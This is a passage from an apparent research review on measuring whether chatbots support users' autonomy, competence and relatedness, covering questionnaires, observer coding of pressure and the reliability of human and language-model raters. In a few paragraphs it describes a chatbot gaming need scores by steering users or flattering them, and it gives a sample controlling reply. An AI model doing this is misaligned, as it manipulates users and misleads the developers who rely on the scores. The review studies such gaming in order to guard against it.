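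Reverse-scoring, as in the original TENS scales, has the same effect. On a seven-point scale, a frustration score of f becomes 8 − f. The first user's average is then (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, and the second user's is (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5. This average is always 4 plus half the net score, so users with equal net scores get the same average.

A developer who cares more about preventing harm could count frustration double, which gives the first user a score of 0 and the second a score of 2. The developer could instead reject any version of the chatbot with average frustration above 2 and choose the remaining version with the highest satisfaction. Either way, the developer has to judge how much harm a given benefit can excuse, which can't be settled with a statistical test.

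It would be a mistake to take the weights from a regression on user satisfaction, because they could reward the chatbot for frustrating people. When Burnell and colleagues put all the spheres into one model, need frustration in the behavior sphere predicted higher overall satisfaction with both Facebook and TikTok. The simple correlations were negative, as one would expect, and Burnell and colleagues suspect that overlap between the scales caused the odd result.

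The two users may also not really differ. The first user's scores are both two points higher, as they would be if that person tended to agree with any statement. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out this tendency, so if Payne and Schimmack are right, the net score is the better one to use. One way to find out is to check whether users with the 6-and-3 pattern behave differently, for example by trying more often to cut down. Until someone does, it makes sense to record both scores and not read much into small differences.

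### Studies that adapted the scales

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found this kind of yes-saying in *Applying and validating the METUX model in Chinese higher education*. They translated the TENS interface, task and life scales for students who used three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi, and added Burnell and colleagues' behavior scale. Among the first 320 students, the scales for adoption, behavior and life worked acceptably, but the four items on competence in the task sphere had an alpha of 0.02, which means they did not work as a scale. Students who agreed with the positive items tended to agree with the negative ones too.

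Zhang and colleagues then reworded the negative items. For example, they changed "I found the interface and controls confusing" to a statement that the interface and controls were clear and easy to understand. With 189 new students, the alpha for competence in the task sphere rose to 0.86. Rewording may not explain all of the improvement. The task autonomy items had not changed, but their alpha fell from 0.88 to 0.63, so the two groups of students evidently differed in other ways.

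Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may have narrowed the range of experiences that the scales capture, since the negative items were the closest to need frustration. People who tend to agree with any statement now also get higher scores. The revised scales are more consistent, but they would be worse at detecting a chatbot that does harm.

Relatedness caused a different problem. Eight undergraduates tried out the questionnaire in interviews and had trouble seeing how items about closeness and belonging applied to a tool they used for studying and looking things up. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept relatedness only in the life scale. People who use companion chatbots might not have had this trouble.

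Moradbakhti, Leichtmann and Mara deal with this in *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* by splitting relatedness in two. Their 12-item scale has three items each for autonomy, competence, relatedness to other people and relatedness to the technology, all rated from 1 to 5. They tested it on 821 people with four technologies: a banking chatbot, a voice assistant, a care robot and an exoskeleton. The four-factor model fitted the chatbot data very well, and each factor correlated at between 0.53 and 0.68 with people's intention to use the chatbot. However, the 355 people in the chatbot sample had only watched a video of it, so they were rating an experience they had to imagine.

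Some of the items don't match self-determination theory. The autonomy items include "I can act independently" and "I feel like I am in control", which are about independence and control rather than willingness. "I feel less alone" counts as relatedness to other people, but a companion chatbot might make someone feel less alone without involving anyone else. One item on relatedness to the technology is "I can imagine building a bond with __". A chatbot rewarded for high scores on it would learn to encourage emotional attachment, so the subscale is more useful as a warning sign than as a target.

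An earlier experiment suggests that autonomy scores can depend on things that have little to do with respect for the user's wishes. Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?*, showed 282 people a video of an AI finance coach with a male or female voice and either more or less capacity to act on its own. Competence and relatedness satisfaction did not change significantly. Autonomy satisfaction changed only among men, who felt more autonomous with a female-voiced coach that took little initiative than with one that took a lot. A developer who trained a chatbot on these men's answers might end up with one that has a female voice and takes little initiative.

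If a chatbot's job is to help people support each other, researchers don't need to settle whether a machine can satisfy relatedness. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three chatbots that led them through personal questions. The first only asked the questions, the second also offered choices, reasons and warmth, and the third also prompted the partners to support each other's needs. Only the third reliably led partners to give each other that support and increased how close they felt. The study avoided most of the difficulties with relatedness items because it measured support from a partner within one conversation, but this approach will not work for someone talking to a chatbot alone.

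### Who should answer, and when?

The questionnaires require different amounts of time with the chatbot. People can answer the climate items after a single conversation, but it makes no sense to ask after one reply whether the chatbot makes it harder to find time for what matters. But preference optimization needs a judgement on each reply. If a user gets ten replies a day for three months, one life score covers about 900 replies and doesn't show which ones helped or harmed the user.

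Scores for need satisfaction in life overall are therefore better suited to comparing whole versions of a chatbot. A developer could assign users at random to two versions and survey them over a long period. Peters and colleagues suggest measuring general need satisfaction at the start and again after three, six and twelve months. The surveys can be short because a single item per need performs nearly as well as the longer scales.

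If the developer randomly assigns users to different versions of the chatbot, it can use the BPNSFS even though the questionnaire doesn't mention the chatbot, because any reliable difference between the groups must come from the version they used. With TENS-Life, users have to work out for themselves how the chatbot has affected their lives. But jobs, health and family affect BPNSFS scores far more than any chatbot does, so the developer would need a large number of users to detect a difference, though the biggest chatbot companies have more than enough.

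Surveys should also include people who have stopped using the chatbot. Burnell and colleagues recruited current users, so their results exclude anyone who had deleted TikTok because it took up too much time. If a developer surveys only current users, a chatbot version that drives away its unhappiest users will appear to be an improvement. A language model could fill in the TENS scales in place of users, but it would be judging the text of a conversation rather than anyone's experience of it.

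### When the chatbot can influence the answers

Peters and colleagues call the three needs "always safe targets for design", because nobody feels too competent or too willing to do what they are doing. Questionnaire scores are not safe targets, even if the needs are, because a chatbot could raise a score without meeting the need. It could steer someone toward a decision and then congratulate them on making up their own mind, or praise poor work so that the person feels more capable than they are. This would be the social reward hacking that Kirk and colleagues describe, with a need score in place of a thumbs-up.

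Need questionnaires still have an advantage over a thumbs-up because they include direct questions about pressure, doubt and lost time, so a user annoyed by a chatbot's nagging can report it. But someone whom the chatbot has skillfully persuaded feels no pressure and will not report any. This problem is worse for questions about a person's whole life, which are the most likely to reveal harm but only make sense after months of use, when the chatbot has had the longest to influence the answers. How far a chatbot could push these scores is an open question.

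The three needs differ in how easily a developer can check the answers. Competence is the easiest to check. If the person with the household budget reports feeling very capable, the developer can ask them to plan next month's spending without the chatbot. For relatedness, the developer can ask friends and family whether they see more or less of the person. Autonomy is the hardest to check because nobody else can directly observe whether a person is acting willingly, but trained observers can look through the transcripts for pressure that the user didn't notice or has come to accept.

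The simplest precaution is to keep the questionnaires out of training. Developers can train on what the chatbot does in conversation, then use the questionnaires to check whether users are better off. Someone other than the chatbot should give the questionnaires, and the answers should never reach the chatbot. This protection weakens if the company keeps releasing whichever version scores best, because after enough releases it will have selected for high scores almost as surely as if it had trained on them.

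## Which things said in a conversation support or undermine autonomy?

To find pressure in a transcript, observers need to know which words count as pressure. Psychologists have studied this mostly by watching teachers, and the most detailed evidence comes from a study of people teaching each other a puzzle. Other researchers have since drawn up longer lists of behaviors for teachers and health counsellors, and a short one for voice assistants. Most of the behaviors are things people say, so a chatbot could say them too. But the same remark can support one person's autonomy and undermine another's, depending on what each wants from the conversation.

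### Seventy-two puzzle lessons

Earlier studies had found 21 behaviors that distinguish autonomy-supportive teachers from controlling ones. In *What Teachers Say and Do to Support Students’ Autonomy*, Reeve and Jang (2006) asked whether these behaviors are related to how autonomous students feel. They argued that if students whose teachers listen a lot feel no more autonomous than other students, then listening isn't autonomy support, even if supportive teachers do more of it.

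They put 144 trainee teachers into 72 pairs and randomly made one of each pair the teacher and the other the student. The teacher spent ten minutes alone with Happy Cubes, a three-dimensional puzzle with seven possible patterns, and then taught it for ten minutes in whatever way seemed best. Afterwards the student rated nine statements from 1 to 7, such as "While puzzle solving, I felt free". Raters then watched the videos and counted or timed each behavior. Warnings that time was running out were too rare to analyze, which left 20 behaviors:

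| Behavior | Example or measure | Correlation with student's sense of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | "You're close" | 0.42 |
| Praise as information | "Good job", after progress | 0.38 |
| Responding to the student's questions and comments | "Yes, you have a good point" | 0.38 |
| Letting the student work in their own way | Seconds | 0.36 |
| Acknowledging the student's perspective | "Yes, this one is difficult" | 0.34 |
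| Listening | Seconds | 0.33 |
| Student talking | Seconds | 0.33 |
| Hints | Suggestions when the student is stuck | 0.33 |
| Offering the seat nearest the puzzle | Yes or no | 0.27 |
| Giving reasons | Why a step might be useful | 0.25 |
| Asking what the student wants | Which pattern to start with | 0.23 |
| Teacher talking | Seconds | 0.07 |
| Praise as a reward | "You're smart" | −0.11 |
| Criticism | Disapproval of the student | −0.16 |
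| Showing finished solutions | Number of patterns | −0.29 |
| Commands | "Flip it over" | −0.29 |
| Holding the puzzle | Seconds | −0.32 |
| "Should" and "have to" | "You should keep doing that" | −0.34 |
| Telling the student a solution | Before they can find it | −0.39 |
| Controlling questions | "Can you move it like I showed you?" | −0.48 |

With 20 tests, some correlations will look significant by chance, so Reeve and Jang lowered the threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.009 for 11 of the tests and 0.011 for the other 9. Eight supports passed, from encouragement down to hints in the table, and so did the six behaviors at the bottom. However, dividing 0.05 by the number of tests in each group gives thresholds about half as large. All eight supports still pass those, but commands and finished solutions narrowly fail.

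Controlling questions, which are commands phrased as questions, had the strongest correlation. With only 72 pairs, the gap between them and plain commands could be chance, but the result is still a reason not to train a chatbot to rephrase its commands as questions. The time teachers spent talking ranged from 38 seconds to nine minutes and had a near-zero correlation, which suggests that a long reply is not controlling just because it is long. The result for criticism is less informative because most teachers hardly criticized.

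### An error in the variance explained

Many of these behaviors overlap. For example, a student can hardly work in their own way while the teacher is holding the puzzle, and the two measures correlated at −0.90. Reeve and Jang therefore used regression to find which behaviors independently predicted autonomy. The supportive behaviors that did were encouragement, time to work in one's own way, and time the student spent talking. The controlling behaviors that did were controlling questions and "should" statements.

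The article gives an R² (the share of variation that the predictors explain) of 0.53 for the three supports and 0.52 for the two controlling behaviors. These figures do not fit the F statistics printed beside them. With k predictors and n students,

R² = kF / (kF + n − k − 1).

For the supports, F is 8.85 with three predictors, so R² is 26.55 / (26.55 + 68), or about 0.28. For the controlling behaviors, F is 12.88 with two predictors, so R² is 25.76 / (25.76 + 69), or about 0.27. Their square roots are 0.53 and 0.52, so the article probably printed R instead of R². Each set of behaviors therefore explains a little over a quarter of the variation in students' autonomy, rather than more than half.

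### Did the teachers cause it?

The study can't show that any of these behaviors made students feel more or less autonomous, because Reeve and Jang did not control what the teachers did. A student who is enjoying the puzzle and chatting about it is easy to encourage, and a teacher is more tempted to take over when a student is stuck. Students who felt more autonomous also solved more patterns by themselves (a correlation of 0.45), so a talent for puzzles could have produced both the feeling of autonomy and the hands-off teaching. Reeve and Jang suspect that teachers and students influenced each other, in which case the correlations probably overstate the teachers' effect.

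There is better evidence that a teacher's overall style matters. *Autonomy-supportive teaching* (Reeve and Cheon, 2021) reviews 51 programs that trained teachers to be more autonomy-supportive, 38 of which were randomized controlled trials. Reeve and Cheon conclude that teachers can learn the style and that students benefit when they do. They describe the style as seven behaviors: taking the student's perspective, inviting students to pursue their interests, presenting activities in ways that satisfy needs (mainly by offering choice), giving reasons, acknowledging negative feelings, using invitational language, and being patient.

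Reeve and Cheon think that students respond to a teacher's whole style rather than to its separate parts. If they are right, a chatbot that often says "you could" but ignores what the user told it will not seem supportive. A developer could still use the separate behaviors to describe a good reply, but should be wary of rewarding each one whenever it appears.

### What the experts put on their lists

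In 2020, Teixeira and colleagues published a classification of 21 techniques for health programs, agreed by a panel of 18 experts. Each technique is listed under the need it mainly supports. *Older Adults' Experiences of Behavior Change Support* (Pettersson, Janols and colleagues, 2021) quotes the classification's definition of a technique as "a distinct, observable, and replicable component of an intervention", which is close to what a developer needs from a training criterion. The autonomy techniques include several that the puzzle study did not cover. For instance, in *The physicAl aCtivity Counselling for young adult cancEr SurvivorS (ACCESS) trial*, counsellors ask people to list their aspirations and values and then explore how exercise might be linked to them.

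The techniques overlap. *Vincular Project*, a plan for a trial on depressive symptoms, quotes Teixeira and colleagues as finding "considerable interrelatedness" among the techniques and the needs they serve.

The equivalent for teaching is much longer. Ahmadi, Noetel and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification System for Teachers’ Motivational Behaviors Recommended in Self-Determination Theory Interventions*, began with 1,151 descriptions of things teachers do and merged them into 73 candidate behaviors. They then surveyed 34 experts in three rounds, showing them the panel's earlier answers each time so that they could reconsider. The experts settled on 57 behaviors and rated the likely effect of each on motivation from −3 to +3. Sixteen of the 57 mainly concern autonomy. These are some of the average ratings:

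- Allowing input or choice: +2.32
- Teaching in ways the student prefers: +2.09
- Giving reasons: +2.02
- Using invitational language: +1.83
- Giving answers instead of letting students work them out: −1.23
- Praising students almost only when they do as they are told: −1.34
- Setting pressuring deadlines: −1.53
- Using pressuring language such as "you must": −2.24

Giving reasons ranks much higher here than in the puzzle study, where it did not meet the stricter threshold. This may be because, as Reeve and Jang had suggested, people don't need a reason to play with an interesting puzzle but may need one for a dull task. A chatbot that helps with tax returns should probably explain itself more than one that helps with crosswords.

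The experts could not agree on which need a teacher undermines by giving away the answer. Ahmadi and colleagues placed it under autonomy because that was the most common choice. The experts also did not reach consensus on giving hints, which were placed under competence, or on showing understanding of the student's point of view, which was placed under relatedness. These disagreements matter if a developer wants to score each need separately, but much less if the aim is just to encourage good replies.

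The ratings are opinions from researchers who were not neutral. To join the panel, they had to have published at least three articles on self-determination theory in the previous five years, including at least one on an intervention. Their agreement shows what the theory recommends, but it doesn't independently confirm that the recommendations work. The survey also left out nearly all context to keep it short enough for busy people to finish.

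### Ten guidelines for voice assistants

For *Designing Conversational Agents* (2021), Yang and Aurisicchio interviewed 14 users of Alexa, Google Assistant or Cortana in 2019. They asked about each of the three needs and based ten guidelines on the answers.

Six of the guidelines are for competence: give users a personalized overview of what the assistant can do, introduce new abilities when they become relevant, be honest about how well they work, keep track of the conversation, answer concisely, and talk politely. The other four are for autonomy: explain why a task failed, learn the user's habits, let users customize commands and responses, and let them see and manage their data. None are for relatedness, because most of the people interviewed had little interest in using an assistant for social purposes.

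These guidelines have little in common with the lists for teachers. Yang and Aurisicchio asked about autonomy in terms of control and flexibility, and the people they interviewed complained mostly about machines that misheard them or played the wrong version of a song. An assistant that obeys perfectly could still pressure people. The assistants of 2019 weren't capable of much persuasion, so their users had little reason to mention pressure.

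People in the interviews wanted the assistant to learn their preferences, but they also wanted to stay in control. These wishes conflict, and still do with chatbots, because an assistant that predicts what someone wants makes the choice for them. One woman, for example, said she often has coffee with breakfast but sometimes has tea. Yang and Aurisicchio suggest that the assistant ask for confirmation when its prediction is uncertain.

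### From a lesson to a text chat

Fourteen of the 21 behaviors in the puzzle study are remarks, and these carry over to text almost unchanged. They include encouragement, reasons, hints, commands, controlling questions and mentions of a deadline. Health researchers already vary such wording in written advice. In *Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication*, people read in one version of a program that they "could try" to bring snack vegetables to work, and in another that they "must" do so.

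A chatbot can also support autonomy when it refuses a request, although refusals aren't on Reeve and Jang's list. If it won't recommend a drug dose, it can give its reason, acknowledge that the refusal is annoying, and say what it can help with, much as the experimenters in the painting study explained their rules to the children.

Six of the behaviors need some translation:

- Listening. A student can see that a teacher is paying attention. A chatbot has to show it by using what the user has said, including the details that make its answer more complicated.
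- The student talking. The nearest measure is the share of the conversation that the user writes, but someone who sends one line may have nothing more to say.
- The teacher talking. This becomes the length of the replies.
- Letting the student work in their own way. The chatbot gives the help that the user asked for and leaves the next step to them.
- Holding the puzzle. The chatbot rewrites a whole report when the user asked about one paragraph, or changes files that nobody asked it to touch.
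- Showing finished solutions. The chatbot produces a complete essay or program before a learner has tried.

Only the seating arrangement has no equivalent in a chat. More of the longer classification for teachers is lost, because many of its behaviors, such as criticizing a student in front of others or grouping students by ability, need a classroom. Tone of voice and gesture are lost as well, and Reeve and Cheon say teachers partly rely on these to show understanding. Patience means something different for a chatbot, which can wait forever without effort. The closest equivalent is probably to drop a suggestion once the user has passed over it.

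### An example: whether to leave a job

Suppose a user writes that they have worked in the same accounts department for six years and now dread Mondays. They have enough savings for four months and a child starting school in September, and they ask whether they should quit. Here are three replies, with a code for each line.

A controlling reply:

| Line | Code |
|---|---|
| "You're far too talented to stay somewhere like that." | Praise used as pressure; the user keeps the compliment only by leaving |
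| "You should hand in your notice this week." | "Should" statement, with a deadline |
| "Why don't you do it now, while you feel brave?" | Controlling question |
| "If you're still there at Christmas, you'll only have yourself to blame." | Guilt |
| "Here is your resignation letter." | Finished solution that nobody asked for |

A neglectful reply:

| Line | Code |
|---|---|
| "Leaving a job is a big decision with pros and cons." | No support; ignores everything the user said |
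| "Some people are happier afterwards and others regret it." | Information too general to use |
| "Only you can decide what is right for you." | Leaves the choice to the user but gives no help with it |
| "Let me know if you have any other questions." | No response to the user's distress |

An autonomy-supportive reply:

| Line | Code |
|---|---|
| "Six years is a long time, and dreading every Monday sounds exhausting." | Acknowledges the user's perspective |
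| "What would you most want from a new job that you don't get now?" | Asks what the user wants |
| "Your savings give you some room, but it could help to work out what September will cost before you set a date." | Invitational suggestion with a reason |
| "You could look around while you're still working, ask for different duties, or give notice and search full time." | Choice, including a way to stay |
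| "If you'd just like my opinion, I'd find something first, because four months can go quickly." | Direct answer with a reason, which the user is free to ignore |

The controlling reply is friendly, and someone who already wanted to resign might love it. Its fourth line is an example of indirect control, which works through guilt, shame or the threat of losing someone's approval. *Autonomy-Supportive and Controlling Teaching in the Classroom* (Jiang, Vauras and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from commands, deadlines and other open pressure. A scale that runs from "supportive" to "controlling" can easily miss indirect control, because guilt has no obvious supportive opposite.

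The neglectful reply contains no pressure, so a developer who penalized only controlling behavior would give it the top score. "Only you can decide" even sounds like autonomy support. But according to Reeve and Cheon, a choice satisfies people's need for autonomy only if they feel competent and informed enough to make it, and this reply gives them no information on which to base a choice. The classification for teachers has a similar gap. It lists "chaotic or absent teaching" among the behaviors that thwart competence, but Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that such teaching may leave needs unmet without actively blocking them.

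Real replies will usually mix support and control. Jiang and colleagues analyzed four lessons by two Finnish teachers and found both in the same lesson, and even within a single stretch of instruction. A chatbot could likewise acknowledge someone's exhaustion in one sentence and tell them to resign in the next, so it makes sense to record support and control separately.

### When a direct answer is welcome

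Telling students the solution had the second most negative correlation in the puzzle study. But the experimenter had asked those students to learn how the puzzle worked, so a teacher who gave away the solution was doing their task for them. Someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol isn't trying to work it out themselves, so it would make no sense to give them a hint instead of the answer.

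Yang and Aurisicchio interviewed a woman who had asked Google Assistant how sweet a new type of blueberry was and got an extract from Wikipedia. She wanted a direct answer, like one a person would give. People can want direct answers to harder questions too. If the user in the accounts department has already spent weeks going over the options and now wants a verdict, a question about their values may feel like an obstacle. Under a literal reading of the puzzle codes, the last line of the supportive reply would count as telling the user a solution, but the user can accept or reject it.

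More choice can also be unwelcome. Pettersson and colleagues studied 25 older adults who used a digital exercise program to prevent falls. Users had to put together their own set of ten exercises. Many valued the freedom, but others found the task laborious and wanted less independence. Ahmadi and colleagues similarly note that teaching in the way students prefer may mean offering fewer choices to those who prefer clear instructions. The two autonomy behaviors that their experts rated highest can therefore conflict.

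Whether praise supports autonomy also depends on context, so an observer can't judge it from the praise alone. Reeve and Jang count "Good job" as helpful information when it marks progress. Ahmadi and colleagues use the same words, followed by "You did it the way I asked you!", as an example of warmth that depends on obedience, which their experts rated at −1.85.

Whether raters code a chatbot's direct answer as supportive or controlling has to depend on the request. A developer could instruct them to mark an answer as controlling if it preempts a user who is trying to learn or decide for themselves, and as supportive if the user freely asked for it. Many requests don't make clear which applies. A student who pastes in a homework question may want to understand it or may just want to finish it, so the chatbot may have to ask.

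### Cultural differences

Self-determination theory holds that everyone needs autonomy, but that people in different cultures can satisfy that need in different ways. Ahmadi and colleagues note that Reeve and Cheon's review covers programs in 17 countries, which gives some support to the claim that everyone needs autonomy. But only about 20% of the expert panel came from countries culturally dissimilar from the United States, and Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the panel's ratings may not generalize well. They give the example of a thumbs-up, which can be praise in the United States and an insult in Bangladesh.

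In the job example, suppose the user comes from a family that makes career decisions together and mentions that their parents want them to stay. A reply that asks what they want "apart from what your parents think" pushes them toward independence, even though it sounds supportive. They may willingly give their parents' views a lot of weight, so it would be better to ask whose opinions matter to them and whether they feel torn.

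Students within the same country can also perceive the same teacher's behavior differently depending on their ethnic or economic background. Translating words like "should" will not make a list of controlling phrases from English-speaking classrooms work in another language, so a developer would have to ask speakers of each language which phrases they experience as pressure.

### Perceived choice and real choice

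The students in the puzzle study rated how much choice they felt they had, which may differ from how much they had. Jiang and colleagues mention an experiment by Furtak and Kunter in which students felt controlled by conditions meant to support their autonomy. Students can also perceive more support than they receive. Reeve and Cheon describe a study by Gurland and Evangelista in which some children heard before a lesson that their new teacher cared most about children's own ideas. Those children later rated the teacher as more autonomy-supportive than children who had heard a more balanced description did. A chatbot that introduces itself as respecting the user's choices might likewise get better ratings, even if it doesn't then respect them.

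Choices also differ in how much they matter. Jiang and colleagues distinguish organizational choices, such as whom to work with, and procedural choices, such as which materials to use, from cognitive choices, in which students evaluate ideas and solutions for themselves. They report that cognitive choices lead to deeper and longer-lasting engagement. A chatbot can offer a choice between a table and a list, but if the user is deciding whether to leave a job, asking which arguments they find convincing would help more.

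A choice can be misleading even when every line looks supportive. If the reply about the job offered three polite options that all involved resigning, an observer coding the wording would record an invitation and a choice, and the user might feel free while the chatbot steered them. Observers should also check whether the options include the obvious alternatives. They could also look at how the chatbot responds when the user turns the advice down. If the user decides to stay in the accounts department, a chatbot that had offered a real choice would help them make Mondays more bearable without bringing up the resignation letter again.

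## Can people and language models score autonomy support reliably in transcripts?

One reader may take "Why don't you do it now, while you feel brave?" as pressure, and another may take it as encouragement. If raters often disagree like this, a transcript's score depends on who rated it, and a developer who trains on the scores mostly teaches the chatbot one rater's taste. Studies of teachers, coaches and counsellors show that trained observers can agree well on many of the relevant behaviors. More recent studies show that language models come fairly close to trained observers on broad categories of counselling talk, but there is little evidence on whether they can recognize autonomy support in particular.

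### How to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two people read the same 100 chatbot turns and flag those that pressure the user. Each flags 10 turns, but only 5 are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%. This is high even though each rater flagged only half of the turns that the other did. A rater who flagged nothing would also agree with each of them 90% of the time.

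Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If two people each flagged 10% of turns at random, both would flag the same turn 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes chance agreement 82%. Kappa is how far the raters got from chance toward perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

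A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the lazy rater would get. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, and it works with any number of raters and most kinds of score. It is different from Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the items on a scale go together.

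Researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC) for ratings on a numerical scale. In its stricter form, the ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between transcripts, rather than from error or differences in how harsh the raters are. Suppose one rater scores five transcripts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores each one point higher. The variance between transcripts is 2.5 and the variance between raters is 0.5, so the ICC is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5), or about 0.83.

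The ICC also depends on how much the transcripts vary. If the first rater gives 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the second again scores each one a point higher, the variance between transcripts is only 0.3 and the ICC falls to 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38, even though the raters differ by as much as before. Transcripts from a single chatbot can be very similar, so a low ICC doesn't always mean that the raters were careless.

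### Watching lessons and reading messages

In 2013 Leen Haerens and colleagues published a tool for rating videos of physical education lessons. An observer divides the lesson into five-minute segments and rates 21 teaching practices in each, from 0 (never) to 3 (all the time). The practices cover autonomy support, relatedness support, and structure before and during an activity.

González-Peño, Franco and Coterón (2021), in *Do Observed Teaching Behaviors Relate to Students’ Engagement in Physical Education?*, used a longer version that also covers controlling, cold and chaotic teaching. They applied it to 37 lessons by seven teachers in Spain and Argentina. Coding each lesson took about three hours. Two observers coded the same 20 segments to check their agreement, and the ICCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.85.

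The seven controlling items correlated weakly with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.46, compared with 0.83 for the three autonomy support items. This is compatible with the high ICCs, because observers can agree on what a teacher did even if teachers who do one controlling thing don't tend to do the others. For example, a teacher who loses patience may never use guilt. Controlling behavior may also have been too rare in these lessons for any pattern to appear. Either way, a developer should count commands, guilt and deadlines separately, because a total for "control" wouldn't show which ones the chatbot used.

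The same tool was much less reliable in the Bristol Girls Dance Project, an after-school program for girls aged 11 and 12. Sebire, Kesten and colleagues (2016) could not film the lessons for ethical reasons, so they rated most items from audio recordings and the rest by observing in person (*Using self-determination theory to promote adolescent girls' physical activity*). Two researchers coded the same six recordings. The ICC was 0.57 for structure during the activity, 0.41 for autonomy support, 0.31 for structure before the activity and 0.01 for relatedness support.

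Audio recordings miss much of what makes a dance teacher seem warm, which may explain the last figure. But there were only six recordings, and all the instructors scored high on relatedness support, so there was little difference between them for an ICC to detect. A text chat is easier to score than a dance lesson in one respect, because the transcript contains every word the user saw and there was no tone of voice or gesture to lose.

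Kilb, Dickhäuser and Mata (2022), in *A theory-based video intervention to enhance communication and engagement in online health communities*, studied written messages, which are much closer to a chat. They looked for six supportive strategies, two for each need, such as offering choices and avoiding controlling language. In their first experiment, 76 people wrote replies to invented Facebook posts about healthy eating. Two psychology students practised on 20 replies, discussed their disagreements, and then separately marked which strategies appeared in another 170. The students agreed on 76.5% to 95.3% of replies, depending on the strategy, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.51 to 0.80.

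The second experiment used real posts in a forum for people trying to exercise more or eat more fruit and vegetables. Percent agreement on 166 posts was higher, at 91.0% to 98.2%, but alpha now ranged from 0.27 to 0.92, probably because some strategies were rare. About two-thirds of the posts contained only one of the six strategies, so the raters mostly agreed that a strategy was absent. The same thing will happen with ordinary chatbot conversations, most of which contain little pressure, so reporting only percent agreement will make almost any rater look reliable.

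### Codes from motivational interviewing

In motivational interviewing, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing something, such as drinking or smoking, instead of arguing for the change. It has well-tested codes for classifying what counsellors say, and several are close to autonomy support or controlling behavior.

The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) classifies every utterance by both counsellor and client. One of its codes, "emphasize control", covers remarks that acknowledge the client's freedom to choose. MISC also separates advice given with permission from advice given without it, and counts orders, warnings and confrontation as inconsistent with motivational interviewing.

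The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) covers only the counsellor. Raters give a session four overall ratings from 1 to 5 and count specific behaviors in a 20-minute segment. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, had a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist apply MITI to transcripts in which language models or a human played the therapist. They practised on 20 example transcripts and three rounds of 10 more before coding 100 transcripts independently. These are the results for the codes that bear most on autonomy:

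| MITI code | What the therapist does | Times it occurred | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Treats the client as an equal | Rated for every transcript | 0.86 |
| Emphasizing autonomy | Points out that the choice is the client's | 8 | 0.83 |
| Seeking collaboration | Invites the client to share in decisions | 85 | 0.42 |
| Persuading with permission | Argues or advises after the client agrees to hear it | 208 | 0.87 |
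| Persuading | Argues or advises without asking | 148 | 0.74 |
| Confronting | Contradicts, blames or shames the client | 329 | 0.99 |

The code closest to autonomy support has a good ICC, but it occurred only eight times in 100 transcripts, so one or two more disagreements could have changed the figure a lot. The confronting code was easy to agree on, probably because the researchers had told a model to play a bossy, impatient counsellor in 15 of the transcripts, which made them clearly different from the rest. The indirect pressure that a friendly chatbot might use would be harder to spot.

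The coders agreed much less about seeking collaboration, with an ICC of 0.42. Jha and colleagues class this as poor, whereas Sebire and colleagues call their 0.41 for autonomy support "moderate". The number itself is more informative than these labels, which are only conventions.

It would be a mistake to copy two of MITI's four overall ratings, which reward therapists for encouraging the client to talk in favor of change and for playing down talk against it. That is reasonable when someone has come to a clinic to stop drinking, but the user who can't decide whether to leave the accounts department has not asked for help leaving. A chatbot that drew out every reason to resign and passed quickly over the reasons to stay would do well on both ratings while steering the user. A developer could use the codes in the table without these two ratings.

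### Handing the coding to a language model

People code transcripts slowly, and preference optimization can require judgements on many thousands of replies. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) automated part of MISC with AutoMISC, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. AutoMISC splits each turn into single thoughts and sorts the counsellor's thoughts into five classes: consistent with motivational interviewing, inconsistent with it, a reflection of what the client said, a question, or other. It uses up to five earlier turns as context.

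The conversations came from 106 smokers who had talked to a chatbot about quitting. Two clinicians with expertise in motivational interviewing and two engineering students coded ten of the conversations by hand. These contained 821 utterances, 580 of them from the chatbot. Fleiss' kappa for the whole group of raters was 0.68 for the counsellor codes and 0.67 for the client codes. AutoMISC's agreement with the two experts on the counsellor codes was a little lower, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.58.

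These figures are respectable, but they don't show that GPT-4o can recognize autonomy support. AutoMISC puts "emphasize control" in the same class as compliments and sympathy, so a rater could agree with it perfectly without distinguishing "it's up to you" from "well done". The test also provided little evidence of whether GPT-4o can detect pressure. GPT-4o rated 98% of the chatbot's utterances as consistent with motivational interviewing, so if the ten test conversations were typical, only about a dozen of their 580 utterances would have been inconsistent. There is better evidence that it can tell very different counsellors apart, since it gave an average of 92% to sessions from a public collection of good counselling and 48% to sessions from a collection of bad counselling.

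A model's apparent reliability can also depend on which person it is compared with. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), a language model and three people rated how clear the goal was in 60 sequences of prompts. The model's weighted kappa was 0.74 with one person but 0.46 and 0.44 with the other two. Depending on the rater, a developer who hired only one would have either thought the model nearly as good as a human or rewritten its instructions. Human raters sometimes agree poorly with each other too. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three coders with counselling training reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.11 when sorting counselling replies into four categories.

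### Do people feel the support that observers see?

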